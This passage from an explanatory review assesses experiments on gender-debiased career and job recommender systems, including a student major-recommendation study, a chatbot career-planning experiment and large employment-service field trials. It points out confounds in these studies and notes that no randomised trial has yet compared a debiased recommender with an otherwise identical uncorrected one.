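The students also said whether they thought men or women dominated each suggested major. Acceptance averaged 0.23 for majors they associated with the other gender, 0.364 for majors they associated with their own, and 0.342 for the rest. Wang and colleagues infer that students' own conscious or unconscious biases help explain why they accepted fewer debiased suggestions.

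The same researchers also described this experiment in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021) and in a longer article, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023). All three accounts cover the same group of students, and nobody appears to have replicated the result with another group.

### What else differed between the two systems

The debiased system also stopped favoring popular majors. In its last step, the recommender scores each major roughly as follows:

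score = match with the student's embedding + popularity term

The popularity term, which statisticians call an intercept, tends to be higher for majors that many people chose. Suppose psychology has a match of 1.0 and a popularity term of 2, while a rare major has a match of 1.2 and a popularity term of −1. Adding the two gives psychology 3.0 and the rare major 0.2, so psychology ranks higher. Without the popularity terms, the rare major ranks higher, with 1.2 to psychology's 1.0.

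Wang and colleagues dropped these terms from the debiased system, although their 2023 article lists only the training data and the gender projection as differences between the systems. The training data had about 12 people per major on average, and as few as three for some. More students would presumably consider psychology than a major that only three people in the data chose. A system that favors popular majors should therefore get more acceptances even if gender plays no part. The researchers don't report how popular the suggested majors were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

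Another problem is that the experiment used separate models for women and men, while job recommenders normally train one model on everybody's data. Even with the same popularity terms, the experiment would have compared a debiased system with an unusually segregated one rather than with the kind a job board would be correcting.

Both systems were also very inaccurate. The table shows their scores in tests on Facebook users whose majors the researchers knew. The scores are NDCG, an accuracy measure that is higher when the right answer is nearer the top of the list. The last column gives the score for a random ordering of the 1,380 majors, assuming each person has one major.

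| NDCG | Gender-aware | Debiased | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three, 2022 article | 0.0009 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 |
| Top three, 2023 article | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | 0.0015 |
| Top ten, 2022 article | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0033 |
| Top ten, 2023 article | 0.0041 | 0.0057 | 0.0033 |

The 2023 figures are probably more reliable because they are averages over 25 random divisions of the data. By those figures, the gender-aware system's top three were about as accurate as a random choice. A system that always put the same major first would score at least 0.01 if 1% of people had chosen that major. The researchers describe the debiased system as fairer "without any loss of prediction accuracy", which is true, but the gender-aware system had almost no accuracy to begin with. The students' lists may have been even less accurate, because they were based on ratings of 48 items, whereas the Facebook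 users had liked more than 200 pages each on average.

The fairness figures also changed between the two articles. In the 2022 article, the debiased system's average gap between women's and men's scores is only 2% smaller than the gender-aware system's (1.119 against 1.145). In the 2023 article, it is 18% smaller (1.189 against 1.452). The 2% figure understates how much the lists given to the 202 students differed. In those lists, the gap was 38% smaller with the debiased system. The gender-aware system suggested computer science only to men, but with the debiased system, computer science made up 4.8% of men's suggestions and 4.1% of women's.

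A more serious problem is that only 18.3% of the students, or about 37 people, were still open to suggestions about their major. Over a quarter were graduate students. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the study's statistical power, but it also affects what acceptance measures. A student who has settled on psychology will probably say "yes" to psychology and "no" to most other majors. A system that suggests popular majors will more often suggest one the student has already chosen, so it will get more acceptances without giving anyone useful advice.

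Because the researchers randomly assigned women and men to the systems, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these students were less willing to consider the majors suggested by this particular debiased system than those suggested by the gender-aware one. The debiased system also had other changes, so the experiment doesn't show that removing information about gender caused the difference, or that the students preferred biased advice. Researchers could test the effect of removing gender information by training one model on everybody, keeping the popularity terms, and subtracting the gender direction for a randomly chosen half of the students.

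### Majors associated with the other gender

The students' reluctance to consider majors they associated with the other gender explains little of the difference in acceptance between the systems. Such majors made up 15% of the gender-aware system's suggestions and 25% of the debiased system's. Moving 10% of suggestions from majors with an average acceptance of 0.342 or 0.364 to majors with an average of 0.23 would lower overall acceptance by 0.011 to 0.013, but the actual difference was 0.093. On these averages, about seven-eighths of the difference must have some other cause, such as the missing popularity terms.

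Almost all of the reluctance came from men. Wang and colleagues (2023) report that men's acceptance was 0.145 for majors they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for majors they saw as male-dominated, while women accepted both kinds about equally. If the debiased system gave men 10 percentage points more female-dominated majors, this difference would lower their acceptance by about 0.03, which is only a third of the overall gap.

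The result for women matters more for debiasing, which often aims to show women male-dominated work they would otherwise miss. In this experiment, women did not reject such suggestions. The researchers suggest that the higher pay and status of many male-dominated careers may attract women to them. But they also cite a 2004 study of Scottish pupils by McQuaid and Bond, in which girls objected even more strongly than boys to working in fields traditionally associated with the other sex. University students may differ from school pupils, and willingness to consider a major is a weak form of commitment.

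The experiment also can't show whether men avoided these majors because of who studies them, since it didn't vary students' beliefs about a major's gender balance. A man who turns down nursing may dislike the work, expect low pay or fear being treated badly. Wang and colleagues recognise that even an unbiased person might avoid a career where they expect discrimination.

Delfino did vary such beliefs, in a field experiment in the UK's national recruitment programme for social workers. Recruitment messages gave potential applicants different impressions of how many men and women do the job, but this had no effect on men's applications. Information that past workers had been less effective did encourage men to apply, and the employer was then able to hire and keep more talented men. Men who had already ruled out social work may never have seen the messages, so the result doesn't prove that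 gender balance is irrelevant to men in general. But the experiment measured real applications, so it is stronger evidence than the students' answers on whether men avoid a job because women dominate it.

### Explanations and nudges

If people turn down suitable suggestions because of gender stereotypes, designers might explain the suggestions better or present them differently. Wang and colleagues invited their 202 participants to a follow-up survey on such designs, and 20 replied. These respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each design would make them more likely to accept the suggestions.

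| Proposed design | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain the system's approach to bias and fairness | 4.20 |
| Suggest the field as a minor or an addition to the current major | 4.10 |
| Describe personal benefits of the career, such as pay | 3.85 |
| Describe benefits to society of debiased recommendations | 3.50 |
| Tell success stories of people of the user's gender | 3.30 |
| Show that the field's gender imbalance is smaller than the user thought | 3.25 |

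Of the possible explanations, students gave the highest rating (4.4) to one about how bias gets into the data, for example because most of the computer scientists in it are men. They gave the lowest (3.9) to a side-by-side comparison of biased and debiased suggestions.

Participants gave success stories a low rating, even though role models are often recommended as a way to get women into male-dominated fields. One participant objected that such stories make the under-represented group look like an anomaly, and wanted to know only which fields matched their interests, not who dominates them.

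These answers are useful for choosing what to test next, but they don't show that any of the designs works. People often misjudge what would persuade them, and those who answer a second survey about fairness may be unusually interested in it. Suggesting a minor probably rated highly partly because many participants had already chosen their major. One student didn't want to switch majors after three years of work but would have added a minor. A job board could test an explanation more directly by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' applications.

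Explaining why a job appears on the list leaves the choice to the user. Describing only a career's benefits to overcome someone's reluctance is persuasion, and it could mislead a woman who is reluctant because she knows how employers in that field treat women.

### Following a chatbot's suggestions

People seem more willing to follow neutral suggestions when they are advising someone else. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, students wrote career plans for invented people alone, with a neutral chatbot, or with a stereotyping one. The researchers counted a plan as stereotyped if people of the invented person's gender made up more than 60% of workers in the recommended occupation.

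| How the students worked | Stereotyped plans by students | Stereotyped plans by the chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without a chatbot | 45.0% | – |
| With the neutral chatbot | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| With the stereotyping chatbot | 71.4% | 74.0% |

Students chose stereotyped occupations about as often as the chatbot suggested them. Those with the neutral chatbot did so slightly less often than students who worked alone, although the difference is only two or three plans and could easily be due to chance. If people strongly preferred stereotyped suggestions, these students might instead have ignored the chatbot and chosen more traditional jobs.

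The stereotyping chatbot had a much clearer effect than the neutral one, which suggests that biased advice can do harm even where neutral advice helps little. But the students were not choosing their own careers, and a person might accept engineering for an invented graduate and still reject it for themselves. The study also required students to send at least three prompts, so they could not ignore the chatbot the way job board users can ignore a list. The neutral chatbot mostly suggested male-dominated occupations to both women and men, so a low rate of stereotyped plans doesn't mean the advice was balanced.

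### What job seekers consider unfair

Job seekers' own ideas of fairness are broader than a gender gap in recommendations. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, looked for fairness concerns among 216,441 posts from 2019 to 2023 on r/jobs, a Reddit forum for job seekers. They found four main themes:

- discrimination based on personal attributes, including some that the law doesn't protect
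- bias in interactions during hiring
- poor judgments of people's qualifications
- the imbalance of power between job seekers and employers

Most of this concerns hiring in general, so changing which ads women see would address only a small part of it. The researchers do apply the last theme to job recommendation and suggest that systems should consider fairness to both job seekers and employers.

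The Reddit posts can't show how much job seekers care about gender gaps in recommendations, because such gaps are hard to notice. A woman who never sees an ad for an electrician's job wouldn't know to complain about it online. Reddit users may also differ from job seekers as a whole, and people who feel wronged have more reason to post.

Surveys of attitudes to hiring software suggest that a fairer algorithm may not be enough to win people's trust. In research cited by He and colleagues, applicants considered algorithmic recruitment less fair even when the outcome favored them, partly because they doubted that an algorithm could recognize what was distinctive about them. Other research they cite found that women viewed hiring algorithms more negatively than men did. If this distrust extends to job recommenders, women might ignore some useful suggestions from a debiased system. Nobody appears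 to have tested this, and a recommendation is less threatening than a rejection because the user can skip it.

### Field experiments with job recommendations

Economists have tested recommendations on far larger groups of job seekers, often together with public employment services. According to a review by Bied and colleagues, many of these trials tried to broaden people's search or direct them toward occupations and employers with better prospects.

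Belot and colleagues (2019) suggested other occupations to job seekers, based on moves that earlier workers had made. The participants considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had previously searched narrowly. This is encouraging for gender debiasing, which also suggests work that people might not have considered. However, past moves between occupations are divided by gender. A suggestion based on them may be easier to act on than one from a debiased system, because people with similar experience have already made the change.

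Hensvik and colleagues worked with the Swedish employment service to test job recommendations based on users' clicks. They randomised both job seekers and vacancies, and found that the recommendations increased applications for the suggested jobs and slightly raised employment. The system was designed to improve matching in general, not to reduce gender differences.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a French trial with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. The system recommended employers that were likely to hire, and matched people to workplaces to produce the most employment overall. The number of people who found short-term contracts rose by 1%.

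Behaghel and colleagues report that an application to a recommended employer was 2.7 times as effective as one to the average employer. The trial's effect was small mainly because it was hard to get people to act on the suggestions, and applications to recommended employers rose only modestly. A debiased recommender would face the same problem, so even a large change in the jobs it recommends to women might produce only a small change in the jobs they get.

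In another analysis by the same team, covering about 1.2 million job seekers and 100,000 workplaces, encouraging people to use the recommendation platform raised job finding among women by 2%. Part of the increase came from greater search effort, which rose more among women than among men. Both women and men also became more likely to get jobs with the employers the system recommended to them.

This is the best evidence that job recommendations can affect women's and men's employment differently, but it doesn't show that the women moved into better-paid or male-dominated work. A recommender could help more women find jobs without changing occupational segregation if it sent them all to occupations where women already work.

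### The missing trial

No published randomised trial appears to have compared a gender-debiased job recommender with an otherwise identical uncorrected one and measured job seekers' applications, hires or pay. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this design.

| Experiment | Gender correction | Who saw the lists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, with other changes | Students | Willingness to consider a major |
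| Geyik and colleagues | Yes | Recruiters | Messages to candidates and replies |
| Behaghel and colleagues | No | Job seekers | Applications and hires |
| Bied and colleagues | No | Job seekers | Clicks, applications and hires |

Without such a trial, nobody knows whether women who see more well-paid or male-dominated jobs apply for them, or whether employers then hire them.

Bied and colleagues show how a recommender can help people by correcting their beliefs about the jobs available, as well as by making search easier. Suppose a woman's prospects without recommendations are worth 10 units to her, but she thinks they are worth only 8 because she doesn't know that local firms are looking for trainee electricians. If recommendations raise the value to 13, she gains 5 units compared with what she expected. Three come from better search and two from learning about jobs she had overlooked. A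 debiased list could be especially valuable to women if they underestimate their opportunities in male-dominated work more than men do. The researchers include this information effect in their model but do not measure it, either overall or by gender.

Competition could reduce the benefit of debiased lists, because some of the women who get jobs through them will displace other applicants. A trial that only compared women who got the new lists with women who didn't would count the first group's extra jobs as a gain, even if they came at the second group's expense. Randomising whole local labour markets as well as individuals would help to separate new matches from displacement. It would also show whether employers hire more women when more women apply, which experiments on recommendation lists alone cannot establish.
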